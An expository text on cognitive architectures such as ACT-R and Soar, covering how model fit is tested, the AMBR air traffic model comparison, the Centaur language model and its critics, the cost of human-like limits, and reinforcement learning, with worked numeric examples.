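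Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied in 2002 that theory development should begin with good fits, though not end with them. They gave six examples of successful theories that first won support by fitting data, three from psychology and three from other sciences, including Kepler's work. Roberts and Pashler answered in *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* that the three examples from outside psychology supported their own view, because it was clear what those theories ruled out. Kepler's third law would have failed if a single planet had broken it. Roberts and Pashler considered the psychological examples flawed, and thought it possible that no enduring theory had won its first support from a good fit alone.

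Rodgers and Rowe are surely right that a model with the wrong reaction times is flawed, so fit is a useful first test. But many models that pass it have nothing else in common with people.

Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, addresses the call for tests that a theory might fail. The prior predictive is the spread of results a model predicts before anyone fits it to the data, and the data prior is the spread of results that scientists consider plausible. If the prior predictive is much narrower than the data prior, many plausible results would contradict the model.

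### How much can an architecture absorb?

Cognitive architectures limit what a modeler can assume, but they still leave many choices open. In ACT-R, retrieving a fact takes F × e^(−A) seconds, where A is the fact's activation and F is a scaling factor that the modeler can set. If a model answers 300 milliseconds too quickly, the modeler can raise F. They can also assume that people have practised the fact less, which lowers A, have the model retrieve a second fact as a check, or split one step into several by adding six rules at 50 milliseconds each. All four changes can correct the average time, but each implies a different account of what people are doing.

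A modeler usually has more freedom in choosing a model's rules than in setting its free parameters. Readers can count the parameters, but they have no obvious way to count the other sets of rules the modeler could have written.

Modelers can give up some of this freedom. They usually keep ACT-R's 50-millisecond cycle and its rate of forgetting the same for every task. In 2000, Marsha Lovett, Larry Daily and Lynne Reder went further by estimating each person's working-memory capacity from one memory task and using that estimate to predict the person's performance on a different task. If the estimate had only reflected noise in the first task, it should not have helped predict performance on the second.

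Brain imaging adds another constraint, because ACT-R links its modules to brain regions. Jelmer Borst and colleagues tested an existing ACT-R model this way in *The Neural Correlates of Problem States* (2010), in which people switched between subtracting and typing. ACT-R's buffer for intermediate results holds one item, so when both tasks required people to keep something in mind, the model had to keep swapping the buffer's contents and slowed down. The researchers used the model to predict activity in five brain regions before they scanned anyone. The scans supported the main prediction, for a region in the parietal cortex that the researchers had linked to this buffer, but some of the other predictions failed.

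That mixed result is more informative than a perfect fit produced after the data were known, because all of the model's predictions could have failed, and some did. Still, scans of this kind provide more evidence about the modules than about the rules, because a different set of rules that used the same buffer at the same moments would predict the same activity.

### Four architectures direct the same air traffic

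The most thorough comparison of architectures came from the US Air Force. In its Agent-Based Modeling and Behavior Representation project (AMBR), four teams modeled people doing the same task. A separate company, BBN Technologies, designed the experiments and collected most of the human data. Gluck, Pew and Young explain in *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures* (2005) that earlier comparisons had usually let each team choose its own task. The four architectures were ACT-R, COGNET/iGEN, DCOG and EPIC-Soar, which joined Soar to a detailed simulation of eyes and hands.

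The task was simplified air traffic control. Aircraft crossed a square of airspace, and the controller had to click on buttons and aircraft in the right order to accept each aircraft from a neighbouring controller, welcome it, and later hand it on. If an aircraft reached the border without clearance, it went into a holding pattern and the controller received 50 penalty points. In one condition, aircraft changed colour when they needed attention. In the other, the controller had to watch the radar, read lists of messages and remember what had already happened.

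*The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Young, 2001) reports that all four models approximated the trends and averages in the human data. But the models used different methods to handle several tasks at once, and people presumably don't use all four, so a good fit is probably not enough to show that a model reasons as people do.

Rosbe, Chong and Kieras (2001), in *Modeling with Perceptual and Memory Constraints*, are unusually open about how well EPIC-Soar performed. The table shows penalty points for scenarios that the teams had available when developing their models. Lower scores are better.

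| Condition | People: range (average) | EPIC-Soar: range (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, high workload | 0–24 (4) | 0 (0) |
| No colour, low workload | 0–70 (20) | 46–50 (49) |
| No colour, medium workload | 0–289 (107) | 54–213 (129) |
| No colour, high workload | 106–674 (319) | 228–1,050 (497) |

The developers said that individual runs tended to fall within the human range, but admitted that the averages and the spread did not match. This is a weak test because the range is so wide. At medium workload, a program that always scored 200 would pass. The trend is not very surprising, since few people would expect a controller to do better with more to do and no colours to help. The final evaluation used fresh scenarios, but the model ran so slowly that the team did only one run per condition and drew very few conclusions from it.

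The team also modified the model for the colour condition. The original could do the task with colours but took no advantage of them, so it would not have behaved like the people who did. The change was reasonable, since people do look at colours, but it means that the difference between the two conditions came partly from the modelers' change to the model.

People also rated how hard they had worked, and the model had to produce similar ratings. The team gave each pending job a weight, which they described as invented, such as 3 for an aircraft ready to hand on and 10 for one stuck in a holding pattern. They then added up the weights and divided by the length of the run. The model's ratings were higher without colour, as people's were. However, in some runs the model's workload rating was low and it performed badly, or the rating was high and it performed well, which surprised its developers.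 They leaned towards calling this a strength, because other researchers had found that people's ratings don't reliably track their performance. They may be right, but if any relationship between the model's ratings and its performance would count in its favour, this result can't be evidence for it.

The team found better evidence by accident. They had changed Soar so that items in working memory faded, as facts do in ACT-R. The model then often forgot which neighbouring controller it was supposed to contact, and had to look back at the aircraft to find out. It clicked on the controller first and the aircraft second, so it looked at the aircraft twice. Clicking on the aircraft first would avoid the second look, and both modelers and test subjects had already said they preferred this order without knowing why. The model had not been built to explain this preference. But the reports were anecdotal,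 and the team had no eye-tracking data to check the explanation. They watched an animation of the model's eye and mouse movements and judged whether these looked right, much as experts had judged TacAir-Soar's flying.

### Predicting a test the modelers hadn't seen

The project's second experiment came closer to what Roberts and Pashler wanted. *The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Pew, 2019) describes how participants, acting as controllers, now had to learn from feedback which aircraft requests to change altitude they should accept. The requests varied by the aircraft's size, its remaining fuel and the turbulence, each of which had two values, making eight kinds of request. For some people, a single property determined the right answer. Others had to learn a rule with exceptions, and the rest had no rule to find, so they had to learn the eight cases separately. Participants also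 had to hand on 0, 12 or 16 aircraft during each ten-minute scenario. This made nine conditions, with ten people in each.

The modelers received the learning data while building their models, so the organizers expected a fairly good fit. The organizers withheld the results of a transfer test that people took after the training. The first versions of the models fit these results less well than the learning data. The teams then saw the results and revised their models, which improved the fit. But because the teams had used the transfer results to make these revisions, only another unseen test could have shown whether the revisions had captured something about people.

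Transfer tests are useful because different strategies can look identical in training. Someone who has learned "accept small aircraft" and someone who has memorized every aircraft in the lesson will give the same answers until a new aircraft appears. Dunn and Nosofsky (2021) used 27 candidate models to study how well researchers can identify such strategies in a common category-learning task. Adding new items without feedback made the models easier to tell apart, but which strategy seemed to explain people's choices depended heavily on the candidate models, the data and the method used to select the best model. AMBR compared four architectures, each with one team's rules, so even the best of them could easily have been a poor account of what people did.

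Christian Lebiere of the ACT-R team was more confident. In *A Theory-Based Model of Cognitive Workload and Its Applications*, he describes the model as validated on the air traffic task by a wide range of behavioural measures. That fairly describes a match in behaviour, and fitting several measures at once is harder than fitting one. Two of DCOG's developers, Eggleston and McCreight (2006), complain in *Distributed Cognition (DCOG)* that cognitive models of the day needed a lot of hand-crafting for each application and behaved less intelligently in new situations. They were introducing their own alternative, so they had a reason to stress these faults.

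### Centaur

In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in Nature, describes Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The team assembled data from 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and wrote out each participant's session in plain English. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices, without writing any rules about how people think.

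In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than cognitive models designed for each task did. Its average error score was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the person's choice. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of about 64 percent, and 0.56 to about 57 percent.

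Predicting the choices of new participants in familiar experiments is a fairly mild test, so the researchers also changed the experiments. Centaur still predicted well when a task about spaceships became one about magic carpets, when a choice between two options became a choice between three, and when the task was a kind of logical reasoning absent from its training data. It also predicted people's moves in a game much better than it predicted artificial players' moves, so it doesn't fit just any sequence of choices. These results make it hard to argue that Centaur had only memorized the experiments it was trained on.

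Centaur's good fit to human data doesn't show how it makes its predictions. When it predicts a choice, its input includes the participant's earlier choices, and a participant who has pressed J in eight of the last ten trials will quite likely press it again. A model could learn many such regularities without using the description of the task. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu suggested in 2025 that Centaur might have learned a shortcut of this kind.

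Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested the idea in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). They removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to give a particular answer every time. A person would have followed the new order. Centaur mostly kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions, and on some tasks it still beat the cognitive models. It generally did best with the correct instructions, so it was using them to some extent. The order was also unlike anything in its training data, where people had always tried to follow the instructions. But a model of how people do a task should surely change its predictions when the task changes.

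In their critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur outside the range of human ability. It recalled as many as 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people usually manage about seven. They also got it to output a reaction time of one millisecond. An ACT-R model would forget most of a 256-digit list because of how its memory works, even without data from people trying to remember that many.

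Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person for a whole session, because the person's real choices keep correcting the model. The AMBR models were not corrected in this way. Binz and colleagues had Centaur complete some tasks on its own and found that its results resembled people's. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues ran a similar test in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) and found that Centaur's behaviour differed systematically from people's, even though it predicted single choices well.

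Binz and colleagues also proposed a use for Centaur that doesn't depend on its reasoning like a person. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from experts of differing reliability. Another language model suggested a simple written strategy for how people chose, and the researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted but the strategy missed. These choices were probably not noise, since Centaur could predict them, so the researchers used them to revise the strategy. The result was a short, readable model that predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

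## Does keeping to human limits cost performance?

A program that keeps to human limits performs worse on tasks that benefit from speed, exact memory or attention to everything at once, but it loses little when the task is to behave like a person. The loss is hard to measure because some models have stricter limits than people do, and because simulating a human limit can take more computing than leaving it out.

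Keeping to human limits clearly hurts performance in small tasks. An ACT-R model needs at least 100 milliseconds to press a button after a signal. It cannot do an addition and a multiplication together as fast as it can do either alone, and it cannot remember a long list of digits presented at one per second. A few lines of ordinary code would have none of these limits. John Anderson and Christian Lebiere counted such limits as successes because people have them too, but they are drawbacks for someone who only wants the arithmetic done.

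### Can a program become faster and more humanlike at once?

TacAir-Soar's developers planned to run more than 200 simulated pilots at once in the 1997 exercise, and a more efficient program would need fewer computers. In *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition*, Jones and Laird (1997) report that they expected to sacrifice some faithfulness to human thought, but every change they made for efficiency seemed to make the program a more plausible model of a pilot.

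They argued that a realistic aircraft, cockpit and set of controls leave fewer ways to fly like an expert. If the program succeeds under those conditions, its reasoning is at least a hypothesis about how a pilot reasons. Having to decide quickly and with little computation narrows the possibilities further.

| What slowed the program | What the developers changed | Why they thought it plausible |
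|---|---|---|
| Rules calculated angles and distances for every aircraft in view | The C code behind the cockpit readings did the sums | A few very modern radars do the same |
| The C code calculated everything about every aircraft | The simulated pilot chose low, medium or high attention for each aircraft and got only that much detail | People focus their attention too |
| The pilot had to keep track of aircraft that had dropped off its radar | The C code kept a fake radar blip moving for each one | A similar aid might help real pilots |
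| Rules calculated where bombs would fall | The C code supplied the predicted point of impact | Combat aircraft already have such a display |

The bombing display is the best of these examples. The developers spent a few days trying to design it before military experts told them that real aircraft already had one. They had reached the same solution as the aircraft designers by working from what the program needed. This suggests that the calculation is too demanding for a human or rule-based pilot to do in a hurry, but it is more evidence about cockpits than about how pilots decide.

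The attention levels concern the pilot's mind more directly, but Jones and Laird admitted that human attention probably works quite differently. They could have tested how similar the two were by checking whether the program overlooked the same aircraft that human pilots did.

The fake radar blips are the least convincing. A human pilot who loses sight of four aircraft in a hard turn has to remember roughly where they were going, and will presumably get some of them wrong. The original program slowed down badly at such moments, which was arguably more humanlike. Jones and Laird took the change as a suggestion for better radar. So a change counted in the model's favour whether or not real aircraft had the device, and it is hard to see what would have counted against the model.

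The developers also judged plausibility themselves. The military experts who evaluated TacAir-Soar saw its manoeuvres, weapons and radio messages, but not its step-by-step reasoning, and nobody compared that reasoning with a record of pilots' thinking. The examples give a reason to doubt that efficiency and resemblance to people always conflict. People and rule-based programs are both slow at deliberate arithmetic, so similar aids can help both. But three of the four changes took work away from the simulated mind, so they don't show that a mind with human limits performs as well as one without them.

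### What might human limits be good for?

Anderson offered a more general defence of human limits. In 1990 he proposed explaining a mental ability by asking what problem it solves and what the best solution would be, given the world people live in. He called this rational analysis, the R in ACT-R. For instance, if searching memory takes effort, a good memory system should first retrieve the item most likely to be needed, and stop when further searching probably isn't worth the effort.

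Anderson and Lael Schooler tested this idea in 1991 on several sources, including headlines in the *New York Times*. The longer it had been since a word last appeared in a headline, the less likely it was to appear on a given day. The likelihood fell along much the same curve as people's memory for things they have learned. People may therefore forget information at roughly the rate it stops being useful.

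In 2020, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths applied similar reasoning to mistakes, which they called resource-rational analysis. A person estimating how long Mars takes to orbit the sun might start from Earth's 365 days and adjust upwards, but stop well short of the right answer, 687. Each adjustment takes time and tends to improve the answer less than the one before, so stopping early can be sensible.

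A theorist who can freely choose how heavily to penalize thinking could make almost any mistake look sensible. The theory is more persuasive when it predicts how mistakes will change. In experiments published in 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues found that people's answers stayed closer to the starting point when taking time was heavily penalized, and moved further from it when errors were.

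Some researchers have also suggested that limits help learning. Jeffrey Elman reported in 1993 that a small neural network failed to learn an artificial grammar from complex sentences, but succeeded when he restricted its memory at first and then let it grow. In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found that similar networks could learn such grammars without the restriction, and sometimes learned them better that way.

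Even if a limit is the best solution for a brain, it may be a poor one for a computer. Forgetting, for example, is useful partly because searching takes effort, and some kinds of search are very easy for computers while others are very hard.

### A vocabulary too big to load

The US Air Force Research Laboratory ran into this problem while building a simulated teammate in ACT-R that would pilot an unmanned aircraft and communicate with two human colleagues, one planning the route and one taking photographs. Human crews doing this job had used 2,500 different words in 19,000 spoken remarks, and the developers expected their model to need 10,000 to 15,000 words and phrases. Douglass, Ball and Rodgers report in *Large Declarative Memories in ACT-R* that when they tried to load WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, into ACT-R's memory for facts, the program ran out of memory after loading 30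 percent of it.

The team had chosen ACT-R partly because they believed that human constraints would lead them to designs that worked. They solved the storage problem by keeping the facts in an ordinary database outside ACT-R, without changing how ACT-R chose among them. They compared the database with ACT-R's own memory using lists of nouns. ACT-R took 103 seconds to load about 80,000 nouns and failed to load 240,000. Connecting to the database took about a tenth of a second, regardless of the number of nouns. ACT-R found words faster when the memory was small, but by about 80,000 nouns the database was clearly faster.

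These figures measure how long the computer took, not the simulated time that ACT-R uses to predict human responses. The database made the simulation practical to run but did not make the simulated pilot any smarter.

The team also switched off activation, the most humanlike part of retrieval, for the comparison. ACT-R normally uses activation to decide, for example, which of eight senses of "dog" fits the context. In an early version of the language model, activation alone determined which word the model retrieved, so ACT-R had to calculate it for every word in memory, which was unworkable even with only 2,500 words. The team went back to looking for an exact match first and, if that failed, considering only words with the same first letter. This shortcut is sensible, but a typing error in the first letter would presumably make it fail, while a human reader might hardly notice the error.

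According to rational analysis, activation saves people a long search, but here calculating activation was itself a long search. The slowdown came from imitating the brain's method on a machine that works differently. It can't have come from a limit on human memory, since people know tens of thousands of words and find them quickly. Better engineering could reduce it. At ICCM (2010), a conference on cognitive modeling, Scott Douglass and Christopher Myers presented a way to calculate activations concurrently, and Nate Derbinsky, John Laird and Bryan Smith presented work on large memories in Soar.

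### When a model's limits are stricter than people's

The simulated teammate also read too slowly. ACT-R split text at spaces and punctuation marks, so it treated "didn't" as three pieces and looked at each in turn. People take about 225 milliseconds per word when reading silently, and at 50 milliseconds per rule, the model would exceed that with five rules. Douglass and colleagues began changing the model to look up "didn't" as a whole, and Mary Freiman and Jerry Ball later wrote a paper on improving its reading rate. A program without a simulated human clock could have processed the three pieces almost instantly, and nobody would have had to work on the problem. But the work also had some practical value, because a crew member who reads much more slowly than its colleagues is not very useful.

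In *Comparing Modeling Idioms in ACT-R and Soar*, Jones, Lebiere and Crossman describe a similar difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between three pegs. Anyone with a little practice can tell at once which peg is spare when the other two are in use. An ACT-R model typically needs one rule to request this fact and another to use it, because the retrieval buffer holds only one fact at a time. To avoid the extra step, a modeler would have to write separate rules for every combination of pegs. In Soar, a single rule can find the spare peg and act on it.

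However, Soar's freedom is also unrealistic. Some Soar models, especially those built for practical use, have hundreds of facts available to their rules at once. Jones, Lebiere and Crossman thought human memory probably lies between Soar and ACT-R. They had no obvious reason to favour either one, since Lebiere helped develop ACT-R and the other two worked at Soar Technology.

Allen Newell complained that psychologists who proposed limits on short-term memory rarely showed that people with those limits could function intelligently. A theory might correctly predict how well people recall lists of words but also imply that they can't follow a story. Since people can follow stories, the theory must be wrong. By the same reasoning, if a model performs worse than people, the limits built into it are probably wrong. A program that resembles people should be able to match their performance, but it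 gives up the chance to exceed it.

### When better than human is too good

For some jobs, designers give up extra performance on purpose. Jones and Laird warned that a simulated pilot could be "too good" because computers can make some decisions much faster than people can. TacAir-Soar's developers had added delays for this reason.

A model that tests software for human users can also be too good, since one that behaves like an expert may never get stuck where ordinary users do. *Constraints in Cognitive Architectures* recommends starting such models as novices and having them learn as people do. In both jobs, human limits are part of what the customer wants. Digital had no such reason to want them in XCON, which only had to configure computers correctly.

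Soar and ACT-R give these limits different priority. The Soar project describes complete rationality as using all available knowledge for every task. It considers this impossible as knowledge grows and time gets short, so it aims for an approximation that a computer can carry out efficiently. Human limits are optional in Soar. For example, it can make items in working memory fade, but Laird reports that agents rarely use this feature because their reasoning usually removes unneeded items.

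In ACT-R the limits are part of the theory, so people who want more capable models have to work around them or change the architecture. In *Explorations in ACT-R Based Cognitive Modeling*, Ball proposed changing the architecture for his language model so that a type of fact could inherit properties from several broader types.

A controlled test of how human limits affect performance would run the same architecture on the same tasks with and without them. Laird suggests a design that could be part of such a test, combining Soar's operators with a small working memory like ACT-R's and perhaps adding a buffer for reporting impasses. He considers it an open question whether this would be enough for the complex reasoning Soar can do now.

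### The Newell test

Anderson and Lebiere wanted psychologists to judge a theory by what it could do as well as by how closely it fitted experimental results. In 2003 they reduced Newell's thirteen requirements for a theory of the mind to twelve and called them the Newell test. They applied it to ACT-R and to classical connectionism, their term for fairly simple neural networks of the kind that became popular in the 1980s.

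| Grade | ACT-R | Classical connectionism |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Working in real time | Relating to the brain |
| Better | Flexible behaviour; adaptive behaviour; coping with a changing world; learning | Adaptive behaviour; language; learning; development |
| Mixed | Using vast knowledge; combining knowledge | Flexible behaviour; coping with a changing world |
| Worse | Language; consciousness; development; relating to the brain | Working in real time; using vast knowledge; combining knowledge; consciousness |
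| Worst | Explaining how the mind evolved | Explaining how the mind evolved |

Anderson and Lebiere graded each theory's strengths relative to its own weaknesses, so a "better" for ACT-R doesn't mean it beats connectionism on that requirement. They originally gave ACT-R letter grades, but after reviewers persuaded them to include connectionism, they decided not to grade their own theory in competition with another.

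ACT-R did best on timing because it assigns a duration to every step, but this also made language difficult. ACT-R models covered only fragments of language, and Anderson and Lebiere left open whether the architecture could process it as fast as people do. They also knew of no ACT-R model with nearly as much knowledge as a person. The largest attempt was a version of WordNet with more than 400,000 facts, which still needed analysis. The Air Force team later found WordNet too big to load.

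Taatgen (2004), in *Poppering the Newell Test*, objected that the test emphasised the areas a theory should cover instead of trying to rule out false predictions. His title refers to the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought scientific theories should be open to refutation. Taatgen, who had built ACT-R models, thought Newell's list could still form the basis of a stricter test. In such a test, ACT-R's limits would be an advantage, because they lead to predictions that experiments can contradict. A program with perfect memory and unlimited speed might meet more of Newell's requirements, but it would not predict when people forget or how long they take.

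## What did statistical and reinforcement learning change?

Statistical and reinforcement learning let ACT-R and Soar improve their choices with experience, but people still had to write most of the rules and decide which features of a situation the programs could learn about. Decisions also became harder to explain, because a choice could depend on numbers built up over thousands of earlier moves.

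In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to choose actions that lead to more reward. Nearly half of all cognitive architectures use it, according to *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016). ACT-R has attached numbers to its facts and rules since it appeared in 1993. Soar had no learned numbers for about twenty years, until Shelley Nason and John Laird added reinforcement learning in the mid-2000s.

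### Activation and utility in ACT-R

ACT-R calculates a fact's base-level activation, B, from the times at which the model has used the fact:

B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

Each t is the number of seconds since one use, and d is the decay rate, which modelers usually set to 0.5. If a model used a fact 1, 4 and 16 seconds ago, the three uses contribute 1, 0.5 and 0.25. These add up to 1.75, and the natural logarithm of 1.75 gives an activation of 0.56. If the model does not use the fact for another 100 seconds, the contributions shrink to nearly equal values of about 0.10, 0.10 and 0.09, and activation falls to −1.24.

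A fact's full activation, A, also includes a boost from related items in the buffers, and some random noise. The probability of retrieving the fact is roughly

P = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s)]

where A here leaves out the noise, τ is a threshold and s sets the amount of noise. With made-up settings of −1.5 for τ and 0.4 for s, and no boost, the probability falls from 99 percent to 66 percent over those 100 seconds. Retrieval time, F × e^(−A), rises from 0.11 to 0.69 seconds if F is 0.2 and we ignore the noise. One number therefore predicts both forgetting and hesitation.

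ACT-R's builders interpret a fact's activation as the log odds that the model will need it. An activation of 0.56 would then mean a 64 percent chance, and −1.24 a 23 percent chance. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), an outsider's tutorial, criticizes the theory for using terms such as "log odds" without proving that the quantities equal what the terms imply. The formula may still fit human memory well, but someone inspecting a model can't assume that the chance is really 64 percent.

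Rules have utilities, which ACT-R updates after a reward:

new U = U + a(R − U)

U is the rule's current utility, R is the reward, and a is the learning rate. If a rule with utility 2 earns a reward of 7 at a learning rate of 0.2, its utility becomes 2 + 0.2 × (7 − 2) = 3. A second reward of 7 raises it to 3.8, and after ten rewards it is about 6.5. When several rules match, ACT-R adds noise to their utilities and fires the rule with the highest total. Modelers still use this mechanism. *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025), for example, uses it to model how people cooperate with an AI partner in a game.

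ACT-R originally calculated a rule's utility with a different formula, which *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (2014) gives as U = PG − C. P is the rule's probability of success, G is the value of the goal, and C is the rule's cost. If the goal is worth 20, a rule that succeeds 90 percent of the time at a cost of 8 has a utility of 10, and so does a rule that succeeds 60 percent of the time at a cost of 2. With the old formula, a modeler could see that the first rule had a higher cost and the second was less likely to succeed. The newer update is simpler and can handle rewards of different sizes, but it keeps only a single utility value for each rule.

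### From a tie to a learned preference in Soar

Suppose a mail robot running Soar can reach an office by a corridor or through a lobby. Its rules propose both routes but don't rank them, so Soar reaches an impasse. To resolve it, the robot works on a subproblem, where it consults its map and estimates 10 seconds for the corridor and 14 for the lobby. It returns these estimates as numeric preferences of −10 and −14, and Soar picks the corridor because its value is higher. Chunking stores a new rule for each route. The corridor's rule gives it a value of −10 whenever the robot considers taking it to the office. On the next delivery, both rules fire, so there is no impasse.

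Reinforcement learning then adjusts the values. In this made-up example, the reward for each trip is minus the number of seconds it took, and Soar moves the value of the chosen route 30 percent of the way towards that reward.

| Trip | Route | Seconds | Corridor value afterwards | Lobby value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | none | none | −10.0 | −14.0 |
| 1 | Corridor | 20 | −13.0 | −14.0 |
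| 2 | Corridor | 10 | −12.1 | −14.0 |
| 3 | Corridor | 20 | −14.5 | −14.0 |
| 4 | Lobby | 14 | −14.5 | −14.0 |

After the third trip the lobby has the higher value, so the robot switches to it.

Most tasks take more than one decision, and the reward may come long after the choice that earned it. Soar therefore treats the value of the next operator as an estimate of the reward still to come. This is temporal-difference learning, and the change to the current operator's value, Q(now), is

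α[r + γQ(next) − Q(now)]

where r is the immediate reward, α is the learning rate, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The manual page Soar's *Reinforcement Learning* works through a case in which two rules give an operator values of 2.3 and −1, for a total of 1.3. The operator earns a reward of 1, and the next operator has a value of 0.5. With α at 0.3 and γ at 0.9, the change is 0.3 × (1 + 0.45 − 1.3) = 0.045, which Soar splits equally between the two rules.

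Soar uses these numbers only when its other preferences don't settle the choice. If someone writes a rule that rejects the corridor when the floor is wet, no learned value can override it. Laird points out that this makes learning faster and safer, since the robot doesn't have to crash to learn to avoid crashing.

Numeric choices caused trouble for chunking, which assumed that reasoning that worked once would work again. *Extending Learning in SOAR* (Laird, 2006) explained that a choice made partly by chance breaks this assumption, and that storing its result as a rule could make a poor early choice permanent. Laird therefore restricted chunking to reasoning in which Soar had very high confidence. By 2022 Soar did not use chunking for any reasoning that relied on numeric preferences, although Laird planned to allow it once Soar had accumulated enough experience.

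Soar also gained two long-term memories in this period. Semantic memory holds general facts, such as the robot's map, and uses activation much as ACT-R does. If the robot has been thinking about a river, for example, "bank" is more likely to retrieve the side of a river than a financial institution. Episodic memory stores a snapshot of the agent's situation after every decision, so the robot can look up where it last saw someone. Li's *Integrating Declarative Long-Term Memory Retrievals into Reinforcement Learning* proposed a way for agents to learn from the task's rewards when looking something up is worthwhile.

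### What the agents learned

In *Soar-RL*, Nason and Laird first tested reinforcement learning on a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The agent started with no idea which moves were good. It received 1 point for getting everyone across and lost 1 for letting the missionaries be outnumbered. By the end of 500 attempts, it usually succeeded. Nason and Laird then added one hand-written rule, to undo the previous move only as a last resort, and the agent learned considerably faster. The longest attempts took about 250 moves without the rule and about 45 with it.

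Their other test was Eaters, a game like Pac-Man in which an agent gets 10 points for bonus food, 5 for normal food and nothing for an empty square. After 20 training games of 600 moves each, one agent had learned values of 50.12 for moving to bonus food, 29.38 for normal food and 5.66 for an empty square. It then performed identically to an agent with simple hand-written rules that preferred bonus food to normal food and normal food to nothing. A second agent, which also considered the squares it could reach on its next move, needed 56 more learned rules and did slightly but consistently better.

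Infinite Mario, a version of the Nintendo game, was much harder. *Relational Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Mario* (Mohan and Laird, 2012) describes an agent that learned which nearby object to deal with first and which buttons to press. It learned to tackle a monster before collecting a coin, because the monster could end the game. But it treated each object separately and failed to learn any useful strategy when two monsters were close together. *An Object-Oriented Approach to Reinforcement Learning in an Action Game* (Mohan and Laird, 2011) also reports promising results in only some versions of the game.

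### Who decides what matters?

The Mario agent received the screen as a grid of 16 by 22 tiles. Hand-written rules turned the tiles into objects, measured their distances from Mario, and marked monsters as threats and coins as reachable. The programmers also supplied the list of things to do, such as tackling a monster or grabbing a coin, from an earlier analysis of how people play. The agent learned only how to choose among them. This improved on earlier work, in which a programmer had set the preferences by hand from the game's instruction booklet. But the programmers had still built in the knowledge that monsters and coins matter, and working that out is a large part of learning to play Mario.

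The mail robot has the same limitation. Suppose its two slow trips down the corridor were both at lunchtime. If someone adds the time of day to the corridor rule's conditions, the same three trips give the corridor a value of −15.1 at lunchtime and leave it at −10 otherwise. The robot then takes the lobby at lunchtime and the corridor the rest of the day. Rewards alone could not have produced this improvement, because they change a rule's value but not its conditions. Chunking does write conditions, but it takes them from the reasoning in the subproblem, which here used only the map.

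Nason and Laird acknowledged that their agent did no reinforcement learning unless a programmer supplied rules with values to adjust. Mathematically, each rule is a feature that is either present or absent, and its value is a weight that learning adjusts. They described the automatic construction of features as poorly understood.

Writing the rules individually soon becomes impractical. In Soar's *Part VI*, a tutorial on reinforcement learning, an agent that measures out water with two jugs finds a nearly ideal strategy after about five attempts, but it needs 144 rules to cover every combination of water levels and actions. A robot on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares with four possible moves would need 4 million. Programmers can instead write a template, which Soar uses to create a rule for each situation the agent encounters, though they still have to choose what goes into the template.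 *A Cognitive Approach to Real-time Rescheduling using SOAR-RL* (2018) used a template for repairing factory schedules, where there were too many possible situations to list in advance.

### Joining the rules to neural networks

A neural network can learn its own features, so several groups have connected one to a symbolic architecture. In 2008 David Jilk, Christian Lebiere, Randall O'Reilly and John Anderson described SAL, which joined ACT-R to Leabra, a neural network modeled on the brain. Leabra recognised objects in a virtual world and ACT-R decided what to do about them. People no longer have to describe every object by hand, but the rules then depend on labels from a network that nobody can read as they can read the rules.

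Ron Sun's architecture CLARION uses a network to make the decisions themselves. The network learns a skill by trial and error, and when one of its actions succeeds, CLARION writes a rule that recommends the same action in similar situations. Later experience widens or narrows the rule. Psychologists call this bottom-up learning, since the skill comes before the explicit knowledge. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) criticises ACT-R for leaving out bottom-up learning.

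In *Reinforcement Learning for Production-Based Cognitive Models*, Brasoveanu and Dotlacil (2021) tried to reduce the hand coding in ACT-R. They compared ACT-R's own utility learning with a simple table of learned values and with deep neural networks, on tasks in which a model had to decide whether a string of letters was a word. ACT-R's method performed poorly on the more complex tasks, which the other methods learned fairly well. In every case, people still wrote the rules, and the model learned when to use each one.

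The model in *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards* (Puebla, 2022) learned to play simple games and selected for itself which relations between objects to base its decisions on. This brought it closer than the Mario agent to learning its own features.

Recent work with Soar mostly keeps the symbolic part and trains a separate component alongside it. Soar's *Publications* lists a 2025 article by Zhou, Cao and colleagues that combines Soar with deep reinforcement learning to decide when a self-driving car should change lanes. Deep reinforcement learning trains a network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in the direction that reduces the error. Soar has its own gradient method for tuning the values of overlapping rules, but it doesn't invent new conditions either.

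### What can a trace still explain?

On its fifth trip the mail robot goes through the lobby, and someone asks why. The trace shows that rules proposed both routes and that Soar chose the one with the higher value, which was the lobby (−14.0, against −14.5 for the corridor). It also rules out some other explanations, such as a rule having rejected the corridor. In that sense the decision is still traceable, and every rule involved is easy to read.

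But the trace doesn't show why the corridor's value is −14.5. Trips of 20, 10 and 20 seconds produced it, but trips of 10, 10 and 24.9 seconds would have produced the same value. The first history suggests that the corridor is often crowded. The second suggests that something blocked it once, in which case the robot should probably go back to using it. Soar's command for displaying learned values wouldn't help, because it would show the same value after three updates in both cases.

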